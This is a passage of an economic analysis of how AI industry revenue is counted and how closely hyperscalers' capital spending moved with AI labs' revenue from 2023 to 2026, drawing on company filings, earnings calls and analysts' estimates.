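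Phones and PCs sold with AI features account for about a third of the gap between IDC's figure and Gartner's higher one, and Dubach attributes much of the rest to a wider count of servers and chips. AI revenue from bundled products is hard to measure. If a software firm adds an AI assistant to a $10 monthly subscription and raises the price to $12, its AI revenue could be counted as zero, $2 or $12, and sales records don't show which is right. Gartner counts the full price of phones and PCs with AI features, which make up $389 billion of its total, though one of its analysts acknowledged that buyers mostly get the AI along with the device rather than choosing it specifically. Gartner's figure for generative AI models is only $14.2 billion, less than the $17.7 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic booked.

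Dubach's range is the most useful of the four for comparison with data-centre spending, but it is a sum of annualised rates rather than a 2025 total. For the labs, it uses rates from early 2026 ($25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic). Using rates from the end of 2025 would lower the sum by about $15 billion, and using revenue booked over the year would lower it further.

A more recent estimate avoids some of these problems. You and Bye report that the newsletter Exponential View put the generative AI industry's annualised revenue at about $175 billion in June 2026, after removing double counting. Interpolating between reports gives OpenAI and Anthropic roughly $90 billion between them at that time, about half the total. Other labs contribute little. Epoch AI believes that no lab apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had direct revenue above $100 million in 2024,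 and by late 2026 it put the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total. Most of the rest must therefore belong to cloud companies and to firms that build products on the labs' models.

### One payment, booked several times

Suppose a law firm pays an AI lab $100 to use its model. The lab pays a cloud company $50 for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 of that on chips. The lab books revenue of $100, the cloud company $50 and the chip maker $30. Adding these up gives $180 of AI revenue, although the law firm paid only $100.

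We can get back to $100 by counting only the final sale, or by adding up what each company keeps after paying the next: $50 at the lab, $20 at the cloud company and $30 at the chip maker. Both methods work only if outsiders can see the payments between the companies, and these are often secret.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts show how much double counting can inflate AI revenue. OpenAI had $13.1 billion in revenue, and Microsoft billed it about $17.3 billion. Adding the two gives more than $30 billion, well over twice OpenAI's revenue.

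The same revenue is counted more times when more companies are in the supply chain. CoreWeave had revenue of about $5.1 billion in 2025, and 67% of it came from Microsoft, which resold the computing to its own customers. Dell sells AI servers at a rate of $36 billion a year, but Nvidia's chips make up most of their cost, and Dubach counts only about $3 billion of that as Dell's own contribution. The revenue of all the sellers he lists adds up to $386 billion a year. Excluding chips reduces the total to $131 billion, and removing resale between the remaining companies leaves about $123 billion.

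The last step is approximate. Dubach subtracts all $11 billion of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models because, in Dubach's view, OpenAI has booked the same money. OpenAI books only its share of those sales, so this subtraction is probably several billion dollars too large. But Microsoft does not say how much of its $37 billion is OpenAI's own payments for computing. If the $37 billion includes most of the $24.1 billion that Microsoft recorded from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, the overlap is much larger than Dubach assumes.

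Revenue figures for firms that sell AI applications need the same care. Efrati reports in *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue* that companies selling models or applications passed that total about two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. A firm that sells a coding assistant pays a lab for the model inside it, so adding the two companies' revenue counts that payment twice.

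### Circular revenue

Double counting overstates total revenue, but some customer has still paid. Circular revenue may not come from a customer at all. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares and the lab spends $8 billion of the money on that company's computing. The cloud company books $8 billion of sales and records the shares as an asset rather than a cost, so the transaction looks like ordinary growth. The lab does receive the computing, but no user has paid for it yet.

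Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years, while Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic in spring 2026 and may add up to $20 billion. Amazon also gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable. Amazon's stake was worth about $74 billion on paper, according to a company filing in April 2026.

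It is usually impossible to trace a dollar from the investor to the lab and back. But dividing a lab's revenue by its computing bill gives the largest share of that bill that customers could have paid. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. It was $7.33 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina 2026). Anthropic's customers could therefore have paid at most 9% of the bill in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Investors, not all of them cloud companies, had to cover the rest. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was about twice its computing bill, so it no longer needed investors' money to pay its suppliers.

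In 2025, OpenAI's bill from Microsoft and Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure totaled about $24.6 billion, while the two labs' combined sales were $17.7 billion. Even if the labs had spent all their sales revenue on these bills, 28% of the money would have had to come from elsewhere. The true share was higher because the labs also had to pay staff and other costs.

The cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's customers. Two unnamed customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). If either was a cloud company or a firm that resells Claude inside its own product, part of Anthropic's revenue came through an intermediary rather than directly from final users.

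The labs' sales are still a better measure of demand than the cloud companies' AI revenue. A large investment in a lab can raise cloud revenue within months even if the lab gains no users, and that revenue would then appear to justify the data centres built to serve the lab.

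## How closely spending and revenue moved together

The five hyperscalers' yearly capex rose about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 14-fold. These changes give an observed elasticity of capex with respect to revenue of about 0.35 and a marginal ratio of about 8. Nobody seems to have published either number, so the elasticities and marginal ratios here are original calculations from published data.

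### The basic calculation

Wachter and Wachter's totals supply capex for 2023 and 2025, and You and Bye's annualised figures supply lab revenue at the end of each of those years (in billions of dollars):

observed elasticity = ln(381/150) ÷ ln(30/2.1) = 0.93 ÷ 2.66 = 0.35

marginal ratio = (381 − 150) ÷ (30 − 2.1) = 231 ÷ 27.9 = 8.3

Capex rose by about 27% each time lab revenue doubled, an elasticity of 0.35. Yearly capex rose by $8.30 for every extra dollar of annualised lab revenue (the marginal ratio).

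The elasticity was 0.36 in the first year and 0.34 in the second. These similar values are weak evidence of a stable relationship, because they rest on only two growth rates, too few for a useful margin of error. Any two series that grow at steady rates also have a steady elasticity, even if they are unrelated. The marginal ratio, by contrast, fell from 17 in the first year to 6.6 in the second.

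### Larger in dollars, slower in percentage terms

Capex was 71 times the labs' annualised revenue in 2023 and 13 times in 2025. Over the same period, the dollar gap between them widened from $148 billion to $351 billion. Revenue was therefore catching up with capex in relative terms but falling further behind in dollars.

Both are correct because lab revenue started so close to zero. An extra $27.9 billion multiplied it 14-fold, but the same amount was less than a fifth of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2023. That spending would have had to reach $2.1 trillion in 2025 to grow as fast as lab revenue.

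The low starting point also makes the elasticity depend heavily on the first year chosen. OpenAI's revenue was only $28 million in 2022, according to You and Bye, and comparing five-firm capex with OpenAI's revenue from 2022 to 2025 gives an elasticity of just 0.15. The elasticity is lower mostly because the launch of ChatGPT turned a tiny business into a large one, so it is poor evidence of how hyperscalers respond to revenue once that revenue is substantial.

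### Removing spending that has nothing to do with AI

The elasticity depends more on the choice of baseline capex than on any other assumption. Subtracting a fixed baseline of $150 billion a year from total capex leaves AI capex of $76 billion in 2024 and $231 billion in 2025, so AI capex tripled while total capex rose by 69%. Using AI capex instead of total capex raises the elasticity for 2024 to 2025 from 0.34 to 0.73.

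A fixed baseline is probably too low for the later years. If ordinary spending started at $155 billion in 2022 and grew 10% a year, AI capex rose from $38 billion in 2024 to $175 billion in 2025, and the elasticity is 0.99. The newsletter Exponential View also uses a rising baseline. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarises the newsletter's research, reports a forecast that hyperscalers and neoclouds will spend $848 billion on capex in 2026, $535 billion of it above the pre-AI trend. That puts ordinary spending at $313 billion, about twice the fixed baseline, although the forecast covers a wider group of firms.

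Assuming that AI made up 75% of capex every year doesn't change the elasticity, because a constant share cancels out. But the assumption ignores that the AI share almost certainly rose.

Chip sales provide a measure of AI spending that doesn't depend on the baseline. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $47.5 billion in the financial year that roughly matches 2023 and $115.2 billion in the next, which gives an elasticity of 0.78 against the labs' revenue growth during 2024. Scaling up nine months of sales gives $175 billion for the following year, which is an underestimate because sales were still rising. The elasticity over the two years is therefore at least 0.49.

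Revenue also has a baseline problem, because the capex series includes spending on a large older business, while the lab series includes almost no revenue from before ChatGPT. Suppose, hypothetically, that the hyperscalers earned a constant $10 billion a year from older AI, such as software that chooses advertisements. Adding that income to the lab series would reduce revenue growth from 14-fold to 3.3-fold and raise the elasticity for 2023 to 2025 from 0.35 to 0.78. Comparing a broad measure of spending with a narrow measure of revenue is therefore one reason the basic estimate is so low.

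### Leases, accounting years and delays

Accounting choices make much less difference. The quarterly figures in the Federal Reserve's *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) put Microsoft on the same calendar as Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The four firms' cash capex rose from $147 billion in 2023 to $376 billion in 2025, and the elasticity is again 0.35. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows a wider total rising from $154 billion to $416 billion, which gives an elasticity of 0.37.

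Annualised revenue at the end of December mostly reflects one month's sales, so fourth-quarter capex is a closer match than full-year capex. The four firms' capex was $42.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2023 and $118.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Federal Reserve figures. On this basis, the elasticity is 0.38, and the marginal ratio, with capex also annualised, is 10.9.

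Including new finance leases has a similar effect. Voronoi, a data graphics site, puts the five firms' capex at $448 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI's lease-inclusive trend implies the same figure. Starting from about $163 billion in 2023, with Microsoft's leases included, the elasticity is 0.38. Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of 72% a year gives 0.41, and its confidence interval of 66% to 78% gives 0.38 to 0.43. That range reflects uncertainty about the capex trend but not the larger uncertainty about what counts as AI spending.

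Delays between deciding to spend and paying matter more. If the hyperscalers set their 2025 budgets after seeing revenue growth in 2024, the rise in capex from 2024 to 2025 should be compared with the rise in revenue a year earlier. Lab revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.6-fold in 2025, so this pairing raises the elasticity from 0.34 to 0.46. It also raises the marginal ratio from 6.6 to 35, because the labs added only $4.4 billion of annualised revenue in 2024. Pairing capex growth in 2024 with revenue growth in 2025, as if spending came first, gives an elasticity of 0.27, but we can't tell from these calculations which order is right.

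Reasonable adjustments can also have a large combined effect. Subtracting the $150 billion baseline and using the previous year's revenue growth together give an elasticity of 0.98, nearly three times the basic estimate.

### Broader measures of revenue

The labs' sales rose faster than the AI market as a whole, so broader measures of revenue give higher elasticities. Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that business spending on generative AI rose 3.2-fold, from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025. The elasticity of total capex with respect to this measure is 0.45, or 0.95 after subtracting the $150 billion baseline.

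Exponential View's estimates cover consumers and businesses and remove double counting. They show that customers paid $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*. *The State of the AI Economy*, a summary on a forum for British investment professionals, reports growth of around 35% a quarter for more than a year. Working backwards at that rate gives revenue of about $9 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and about $60 billion for all of 2025.

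The forum summary gives revenue of $110 billion for 2025, but The Business Engineer describes the same figure as revenue over the latest 12 months. The second description fits better, because at 35% growth a quarter, revenue from July 2025 to June 2026 comes to $109 billion.

Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, the four largest hyperscalers' cash capex rose from $71.9 billion to $129.8 billion. Using Exponential View's broader measure of AI revenue, the elasticity is 0.49 and the marginal ratio is 2.8, meaning that yearly capex rose by $2.80 for each extra dollar customers paid. The basic calculation gives $8.30. Part of the difference is due to the later period covered here.

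Microsoft's disclosures allow a similar calculation. Its annualised AI revenue rose 175% in the year to December 2024, to $13 billion. In the year to March 2026 it rose 123%, to $37 billion, according to Wachter and Wachter. Microsoft's quarterly cash capex rose 62% over the first of those years and 84% over the second, so the elasticity rose from 0.48 to 0.76. The marginal ratio barely changed, from 2.9 to 2.8. In the lab series, by contrast, the elasticity held steady and the marginal ratio fell. Microsoft's AI revenue includes payments that OpenAI made partly with investors' money, and its cash capex leaves out most of its leases.

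The main results are as follows. "Labs" means OpenAI and Anthropic, and their revenue is annualised unless the table gives another basis.

| Spending | Revenue | Period | Elasticity | Marginal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-firm capex | Labs | 2023–25 | 0.35 | 8.3 |
| Five-firm capex | Labs, booked over the year | 2023–25 | 0.33 | 13.9 |
| Five-firm capex with leases | Labs | 2023–25 | 0.38 | 10.2 |
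| Nvidia's data-centre sales | Labs | 2023–25 | at least 0.49 | at least 4.6 |
| Five-firm capex | Labs | 2024–25 | 0.34 | 6.6 |
| Five-firm capex minus $150 billion | Labs | 2024–25 | 0.73 | 6.6 |
| Five-firm capex minus a baseline growing 10% a year | Labs | 2024–25 | 0.99 | 5.8 |
| Five-firm capex | Labs, one year earlier | 2024–25 | 0.46 | 35 |
| Five-firm capex | Business spending on generative AI | 2024–25 | 0.45 | 6.1 |
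| Five-firm capex minus $150 billion | Business spending on generative AI | 2024–25 | 0.95 | 6.1 |
| Four-firm cash capex | All generative AI revenue | First quarter, 2025–26 | 0.49 | 2.8 |

The elasticity of total capex is between a third and a half on every measure in the table, and the elasticity of AI capex alone is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The range for AI capex is closer to the elasticity used in an economic model of AI investment, but it depends on a baseline that nobody can observe. The 0.35 estimate is easy to reproduce but probably understates how strongly AI investment moved with AI revenue.

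### The dispute over levels

Public debate has mostly been about the size of spending relative to revenue rather than how fast each grew. The best-known calculation is in David Cahn's *AI's $200B Question*, which the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in September 2023. Cahn asked how much of the build-out was linked to real end-customer demand and how much was in anticipation of future demand.

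The calculation started from Nvidia's chip sales, which analysts expected to reach $50 billion a year. Cahn assumed that every dollar spent on chips required another dollar for the energy to run them, bringing the total to $100 billion. The companies using the chips would also need a 50% margin, so they would need $200 billion in revenue over the chips' lifetime. Cahn then assumed yearly AI revenue of $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for six other companies. These placeholders were deliberately generous, when OpenAI was reportedly making about $1 billion a year, but revenue would still fall at least $125 billion short for each year of chip purchases.

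The same method gave a much larger figure in June 2024. Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question* put the required revenue at $600 billion and the gap at $500 billion, even after allowing for AI revenue at a few more companies. By then, OpenAI's revenue had reached $3.4 billion. *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) put the required revenue at $840 billion for June 2025 and $1.5 trillion for July 2026.

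Cahn's figures follow the same pattern as capex. The required revenue was 200 times OpenAI's revenue in September 2023 and about 14 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, while the gap in dollars grew about sevenfold. Cahn acknowledged in 2026 that Anthropic's growth and AI coding tools had made it clearer how the spending could pay off.

The size of the gap in any one year is open to question, because Cahn subtracts one year's revenue from revenue that the chips have several years to earn. The subtraction works if capex stays constant. If companies buy $100 billion of equipment every year, and each year's purchases must earn $200 billion over five years, each must earn $40 billion a year. Once five years of purchases are in use, the total is $200 billion a year. When capex is growing quickly, most of the equipment in use still has most of its life left.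 At 72% annual growth, with earnings spread evenly over five years, revenue in the current year has to be only about 45% of Cahn's figure, or $670 billion for 2026.

The chip multiplier is also uncertain. Cahn originally doubled chip spending to cover energy, but in later versions the doubling also covers buildings and other equipment. According to The Business Engineer, chips have risen from 40% to 60% of the cost of building a data centre. At 60%, the multiplier should be about 1.7 instead of 2, which lowers the $1.5 trillion figure to $1.25 trillion. Cahn expects the figure to be too low, because Nvidia's sales exclude other companies' chips and the rising cost of memory. Doubling hyperscalers' forecast 2026 data-centre capex of roughly $750 billion also gives $1.5 trillion.

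Exponential View compares revenue with depreciation, the share of equipment costs charged to each year. It spreads the cost of chips over six years and buildings over 14. On its figures, quarterly AI revenue exceeded the depreciation of AI equipment for the first time in the last quarter of 2025. Depreciation for 2026 comes to about $111 billion, so a 50% margin requires about $223 billion of revenue. If revenue kept growing 35% a quarter, it would total about $199 billion in 2026, about $24 billion less than required. This test is much easier to pass than Cahn's, partly because it counts only capex above the pre-AI trend and assumes that chips last six years. Wachter and Wachter use a depreciation rate of 25%, equivalent to a four-year life.

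More optimistic analysts compare capex with all hyperscaler revenue from digital services. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) covers 20 large cloud and internet companies, which spent $127 billion on capex in the second quarter of 2025, 72% more than a year earlier. They earned $301 billion from cloud services, software, search and social media, out of total revenue of $720 billion. Capex had risen from under 9% of revenue in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025, about the same share as at telephone companies. Synergy concluded that the hyperscalers could comfortably afford the increase.

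That comparison is good evidence that the companies could pay their bills in 2025, but weak evidence that AI was earning a return, because most of the $301 billion came from businesses that existed before ChatGPT. Comparing the companies with telephone companies also favors them, since ducts and cables last much longer than AI chips.

Synergy Research Group also estimates that generative AI was adding $50 billion a quarter to the revenue of digital services, beyond their existing growth. This is about four times what Exponential View's growth rate implies for the same quarter, and it presumably includes extra advertising revenue that most counts of AI sales leave out. But the growth of digital services provides little support for such a large effect. Their revenue had doubled since early 2021, growing by about 18% a year, and its average growth over the previous eight quarters was also 18%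 a year. The $50 billion estimate can therefore be right only if growth would have slowed sharply without generative AI.

The elasticity of capital spending to revenue from all digital services is about 3.3 (ln 1.72 ÷ ln 1.18). Spending grew much faster than revenue, the reverse of the result for the labs, even though capex was less than half the size of revenue. Poleg's *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* similarly finds that the five hyperscalers' capex has grown more than twice as fast as their total revenue since 2021. Spending can look small but fast-growing against a broad revenue measure, and large but slow-growing against lab revenue.

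A ratio based on industry-wide AI revenue falls between these extremes. Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, calculates that AI investment fell from 6.1 times AI revenue in early 2025 to 4.7 times five months later, and expects it to approach three. During the telecoms boom, which ended in a crash, investment peaked at four times revenue. Azhar finds the decline in the AI ratio reassuring, but at 4.7 it was still above the telecoms peak.

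### Extending the calculation to 2026

The elasticity for the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 0.35, the same as for 2023 to 2025. The four largest hyperscalers' quarterly capex rose 84% over the year, by Fitzgerald's count, while the labs' annualised revenue rose from about $18 billion in the summer of 2025 to $105 billion in August 2026.

The marginal ratio fell to $4.40 of extra capex per extra dollar of revenue, about half its earlier value of $8.30. It had to fall if the elasticity stayed the same, because for small changes it equals the elasticity multiplied by the capex-to-revenue ratio, which falls when revenue grows faster than capex in percentage terms. A forecast that applied the old ratio to the labs' extra $87 billion of revenue would have predicted an increase in annualized capex of about $720 billion, but the actual increase was about $384 billion.

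For 2026 as a whole, both sides of the calculation are forecasts. The companies' October guidance, together with the earlier forecast for Oracle, puts five-firm capex at around $795 billion, compared with $448 billion in 2025 including leases. Revenue at the start of 2027 is much harder to predict, so three cases are useful:

| Forecast for the labs' annualised revenue at the start of 2027 | Elasticity | Marginal ratio |
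|---|---|---|
| $105 billion: no growth after August 2026 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| $138 billion: the same growth as in 2025 | 0.38 | 3.2 |
| $225 billion: the pace of January to August 2026 continues | 0.28 | 1.8 |

The first case is already too low, because OpenAI's revenue kept growing after August. In early 2026 the labs' revenue grew at a rate equivalent to 7.5-fold a year, the rate in the third case, according to calculations by You and Bye, who also note signs that growth was slowing. The labs nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter and then took around four months to double it again.

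The baseline affects the elasticity less in 2026 because AI makes up more of total capex. Subtracting $162 billion a year, the five firms' lease-inclusive capex in 2022, raises the middle-case elasticity from 0.38 to 0.52. Subtracting a similar amount from cash capex more than doubled the elasticity for 2024 to 2025.

Forecasts for later years do not assume that the relationship will hold. In analysts' estimates compiled by Vanguard, hyperscaler capex rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If AI revenue grew by even 30% a year from 2027 to 2030, the elasticity over those years would be only about 0.1.

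## Which moved first: evidence from timing and from differences between firms

Microsoft began to raise its AI spending in spring 2023, when AI added about one percentage point to the growth of Azure, its cloud platform. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta followed in 2024. The early increases came before AI revenue of a similar size. This timing fits the expected-income hypothesis better than reinvestment. It is weaker evidence against the accelerator than against reinvestment, because managers could see orders and usage growing before either turned into revenue.

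### 2023: Microsoft moves early

Microsoft's results calls give the clearest record of the timing, because the company reported both its capex and AI's contribution to Azure's growth. They also include its guidance, meaning its public forecast of its own capex. The capex figures here include finance leases:

| Results call | Capex in the latest quarter | AI's contribution to Azure's growth | Guidance |
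|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $7.8 billion | About 1 point, expected in the next quarter | A "material" rise in the next quarter |
| July 2023 | $10.7 billion | About 1 point | A rise in every quarter to June 2024 |
| April 2024 | $14.0 billion | 7 points | Higher capex in the year to June 2025 |
| January 2025 | $22.6 billion | 13 points | Similar spending for two quarters, then slower growth |

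In April 2023, Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, attributed the coming increase in capital spending to AI infrastructure and said she expected "the resulting revenue to grow over time". On the July call, she said Microsoft was spending to meet "demand signals", but growth from AI services would be "gradual" and come mostly in the first half of 2024.

The July figures show a wide gap between spending and revenue. Azure's business segment had revenue of $24.0 billion that quarter, up 15% from about $21 billion a year earlier. Azure is only part of that segment, so one point of its growth was worth at most $210 million a quarter. Microsoft's capex rose by $2.9 billion from one quarter to the next. Even if only a third of that increase was for AI, it was more than four times the quarterly revenue that AI had added at Azure over a whole year.

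In their report on the July results, Malik and Nellis described heavy AI spending that revenue growth had not yet matched. Microsoft's head of investor relations told them that the spending reflected the demand the company expected. The phrase "demand signals" clearly meant more than sales already made, but it could include anything from a signed contract to a customer's enquiry, so it doesn't show how firm the evidence was.

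The other large builders moved later. Platformonomics gives these yearly changes in capex:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +45% | +83% | +56% |
| Amazon's AWS | Fell | Doubled | +81% |
| Alphabet | About flat | +63% | +74% |
| Meta | Fell | +40% | +84% |

Platformonomics attributes Microsoft's head start to its partnership with OpenAI. In April 2023, Hood described OpenAI as an Azure customer like any other, so Microsoft could presumably see ChatGPT's use of its servers growing well before the revenue became large. Microsoft's early move would then have been a response to real demand that hardly showed yet in its sales figures.

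### 2024: revenue arrives and Microsoft pauses

In the first quarter of 2024, AI added seven percentage points to Azure's growth. Keith Weiss, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, noted on the April earnings call that Microsoft's capital spending was on track to rise by more than 50% that financial year, to over $50 billion. He said the investment was coming "well ahead of the revenue contribution".

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, replied that the company would allocate whatever capital it needed for training new models to stay a leader, but that spending on inference, which means running finished models for customers, would follow demand. Hood added that capex over the next year would depend on demand and on how widely customers adopted the services.

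If Microsoft set its budgets this way, AI revenue affected capex mainly through inference, while training spending depended on what managers believed AI leadership would be worth. Outsiders can't test this, because Microsoft did not publish the split between training and inference spending, and the same chips can often handle both.

A similar distinction applies to buildings and servers. A company can order servers to meet the coming year's sales, but it has to start a building on a much longer forecast. In January 2025, Hood said that more than half of Microsoft's cloud and AI spending in the latest quarter had gone into assets that would earn money for 15 years or more. She said spending would then begin to shift back towards servers, which she called "more correlated to revenue growth".

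Microsoft's spending plans and AI revenue also moved in opposite directions in late 2024. Platformonomics reports that the company slowed construction, gave up gigawatts of data-centre leases and told investors that capex growth would slow. Its AI revenue was growing 175% a year at the time. Under an accelerator model based on current AI sales, Microsoft would have built more.

The pause came during a renegotiation that ended Microsoft's position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Expectations about OpenAI's future orders probably influenced the pause more than that year's sales did. According to Platformonomics, Microsoft reversed the guidance a quarter later, and its capex reached roughly $35 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

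### The DeepSeek shock of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models it claimed could match or beat Western ones at a fraction of the cost. If AI needed much less computing than expected, the hyperscalers' planned data centres would be too large. DeepSeek had not yet had time to affect their sales, so if they had immediately cut their spending guidance, they would have been responding only to expectations.

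No such cut followed. Meta had announced capex of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 a week before its results call and two days after OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle unveiled a $500 billion data-centre project, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Weighs In on DeepSeek and AI Spending*. Meta kept that range on the call. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said it was too early to know how DeepSeek would affect capex, according to the transcript published by Fortune (2025). He also argued that newer models give better answers when they do more computing for each question, so cheaper training need not reduce the total amount of computing.

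Microsoft kept its quarterly spending steady, as it had planned. Nadella said the company needed to spend to overcome capacity shortages (*Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*, The Irish Times, 2025). A week later, Amazon forecast capex of around $100 billion or more for 2025, and Alphabet had already forecast $75 billion (Fortune, 2025).

Nadella welcomed cheaper AI because customers would use more of it. RCR Wireless News' *AI infrastructure investment updates from Microsoft, Meta* reported that both companies saw DeepSeek as a catalyst. This argument requires usage to respond strongly to price. If the computing needed for each task falls by half, customers must run more than twice as many tasks for total computing to rise. Both companies had an interest in saying that demand would respond this strongly. But the labs' annualised revenue grew 4.6-fold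 during 2025, so there was no sign of a collapse in demand.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta went on to spend about $295 billion, 24% more than their early guidance of about $238 billion (using the midpoint of Meta's range). Managers may have raised their budgets because AI sales were strong, or they may have started with cautious forecasts.

The DeepSeek episode is a weak test of the expected-income hypothesis because investors' expectations changed sharply but managers' may not have. The companies had also already committed some of the year's spending, and they could not have redesigned a building programme in a few days.

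### When capacity limits revenue

Cloud companies repeatedly said that they could have sold more AI computing if they had owned more of it. In such a shortage, revenue equals capacity multiplied by price, whatever the level of demand, so capital spending causes revenue. A feedback model requires the reverse, that revenue causes capital spending.

Suppose a cloud company can supply $10 billion of AI computing a year and its customers want $13 billion, so its revenue is $10 billion. If new servers add $2 billion of capacity, revenue rises to $12 billion even though demand has not changed. If demand instead rises to $15 billion and the company adds no servers, revenue stays at $10 billion, although the company has a stronger reason to order more servers.

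Microsoft's AI revenue at Azure beat expectations in the last quarter of 2024, and Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, credited staff who had brought forward some deliveries, "even by weeks". Nine months earlier, she had linked AI's contribution to Azure's growth with the inference capacity that Microsoft had available to sell.

Amazon described the same problem. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in February 2025 that AWS had a multibillion-dollar AI business growing at triple-digit rates and "could be growing faster" with more capacity, according to CIO Dive. Jassy has also said that AWS pays for land, power, buildings and hardware 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, according to *Same Capex, Different Denominators*, a newsletter on first-quarter 2026 results. Capex would therefore come before revenue at AWS even if every data centre had a customer waiting.

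Companies can also blame a shortage for weak sales that have other causes. A lack of data-centre capacity was holding back Microsoft's AI sales, but it did not explain why Azure's growth fell short in January 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft blamed the lack of capacity, but on the results call Hood said the weakness was in services unrelated to AI and attributed it to changes in how Microsoft sold them through partners.

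Hood expected Microsoft's AI capacity to roughly match near-term demand by June 2025, but demand still exceeded supply a year later. If managers had simply been building too far ahead of demand, spare capacity should have appeared by then.

Shortages distort the observed elasticity in two ways. First, new capacity makes more sales possible, so some of the shared growth in capex and revenue is capex raising revenue, and the elasticity overstates how strongly revenue drives capex. Second, revenue leaves out customers who are waiting for capacity, and companies can respond to that demand by building before the revenue arrives. In January 2025, Microsoft had nearly $300 billion of contracts still to deliver across all its cloud services.

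Some orders are better evidence than others. Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft's new commercial bookings rose 67% from a year earlier, largely because of contracts with OpenAI. OpenAI's sales could not have covered its bills, so those contracts depended partly on its investors' expectations.

### Cloud revenue starts to catch up

The Information compared capex with cloud revenue at Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Capex grew much faster than cloud revenue from 2023 to 2024, but the gap in growth rates later narrowed. Over a 12-month period, Microsoft's capex rose 38% and Azure's revenue 34%, while Google's capex rose 35% and its cloud revenue 31%.

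This sequence is consistent with companies building first and selling later. It is evidence against the simplest version of reinvestment, in which cloud income rises first. But the comparison is weak evidence about AI revenue in particular, because AI services made up only about 16% of Azure's revenue at the end of 2024, and Google's capex also pays for search and YouTube.

"Catching up" also refers only to growth rates. Capex still grew four percentage points faster than cloud revenue at each company, so spending per dollar of cloud revenue kept rising. The narrower gap did not last. According to Platformonomics, capex rose 56% at Microsoft and 74% at Alphabet in all of 2025.

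Cloud growth sped up in early 2026. AWS's revenue rose 28% in the first quarter, its fastest growth in three years, according to *Same Capex, Different Denominators*. Google Cloud's revenue rose 63%, according to M Nadal & Co's *The Same Hand*. Cash capex at the four largest hyperscalers was 81% higher than a year earlier. The revenue growth followed earlier spending, but the companies had since raised their spending again.

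### Differences between firms

If each company set its capex according to its own AI revenue, the companies that sold the most AI should have raised spending the most. The five hyperscalers do not fit that pattern. Their capex growth is calculated from Wachter and Wachter's totals:

| | Capex growth, 2023–25 | AI revenue from customers |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2.8-fold | No dollar figure for its cloud business |
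| Meta | 2.6-fold | Little sold directly |
| Amazon | 2.5-fold | An estimated $15 billion a year at AWS by early 2026 |
| Microsoft | 2.3-fold | $37 billion a year by early 2026 |
| Oracle | 2.3-fold | No dollar figure |

Microsoft had the largest disclosed AI revenue but one of the smallest increases in capex. Meta sold little AI directly and raised its capex more than Microsoft or Amazon did.

Some of this similarity arises because Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years leave out the last months of 2025. Platformonomics' growth rates, which use calendar years and include finance leases, imply that Microsoft's capex rose 2.9-fold. Oracle spent about $35 billion in calendar 2025, against $7 billion to $9 billion a year around 2023, so its capex rose roughly four- to fivefold. AWS's capex rose about 3.6-fold, faster than Amazon's total, because Amazon's spending on warehouses and other projects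 grew more slowly.

On these figures, Oracle and AWS, which both sell computing to other companies, raised capex the most. That is some evidence of a link between capex and customers' orders. But Microsoft's increase was close to Alphabet's and only slightly larger than Meta's, so direct AI revenue still explains little of the difference among these three.

Capex as a share of sales shows a similar pattern. In *Hyperscaler Capex 2026*, Chalfin and Pugh (2026) expected capex to equal 86% of sales at Oracle, 54% at Meta, 47% at Microsoft, 46% at Alphabet and 25% at Amazon. Meta was the only one of the five without a cloud business, yet it was expected to spend a larger share of its sales than Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon.

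Meta arguably earns money from AI through advertising. Susan Li, its finance chief, said in January 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to the existing business. She reported that a new machine-learning system for choosing ads had raised their quality by 8% in tests. Advertisers were spending at a rate of more than $20 billion a year through Meta's automated shopping campaigns, up 70% from a year earlier.

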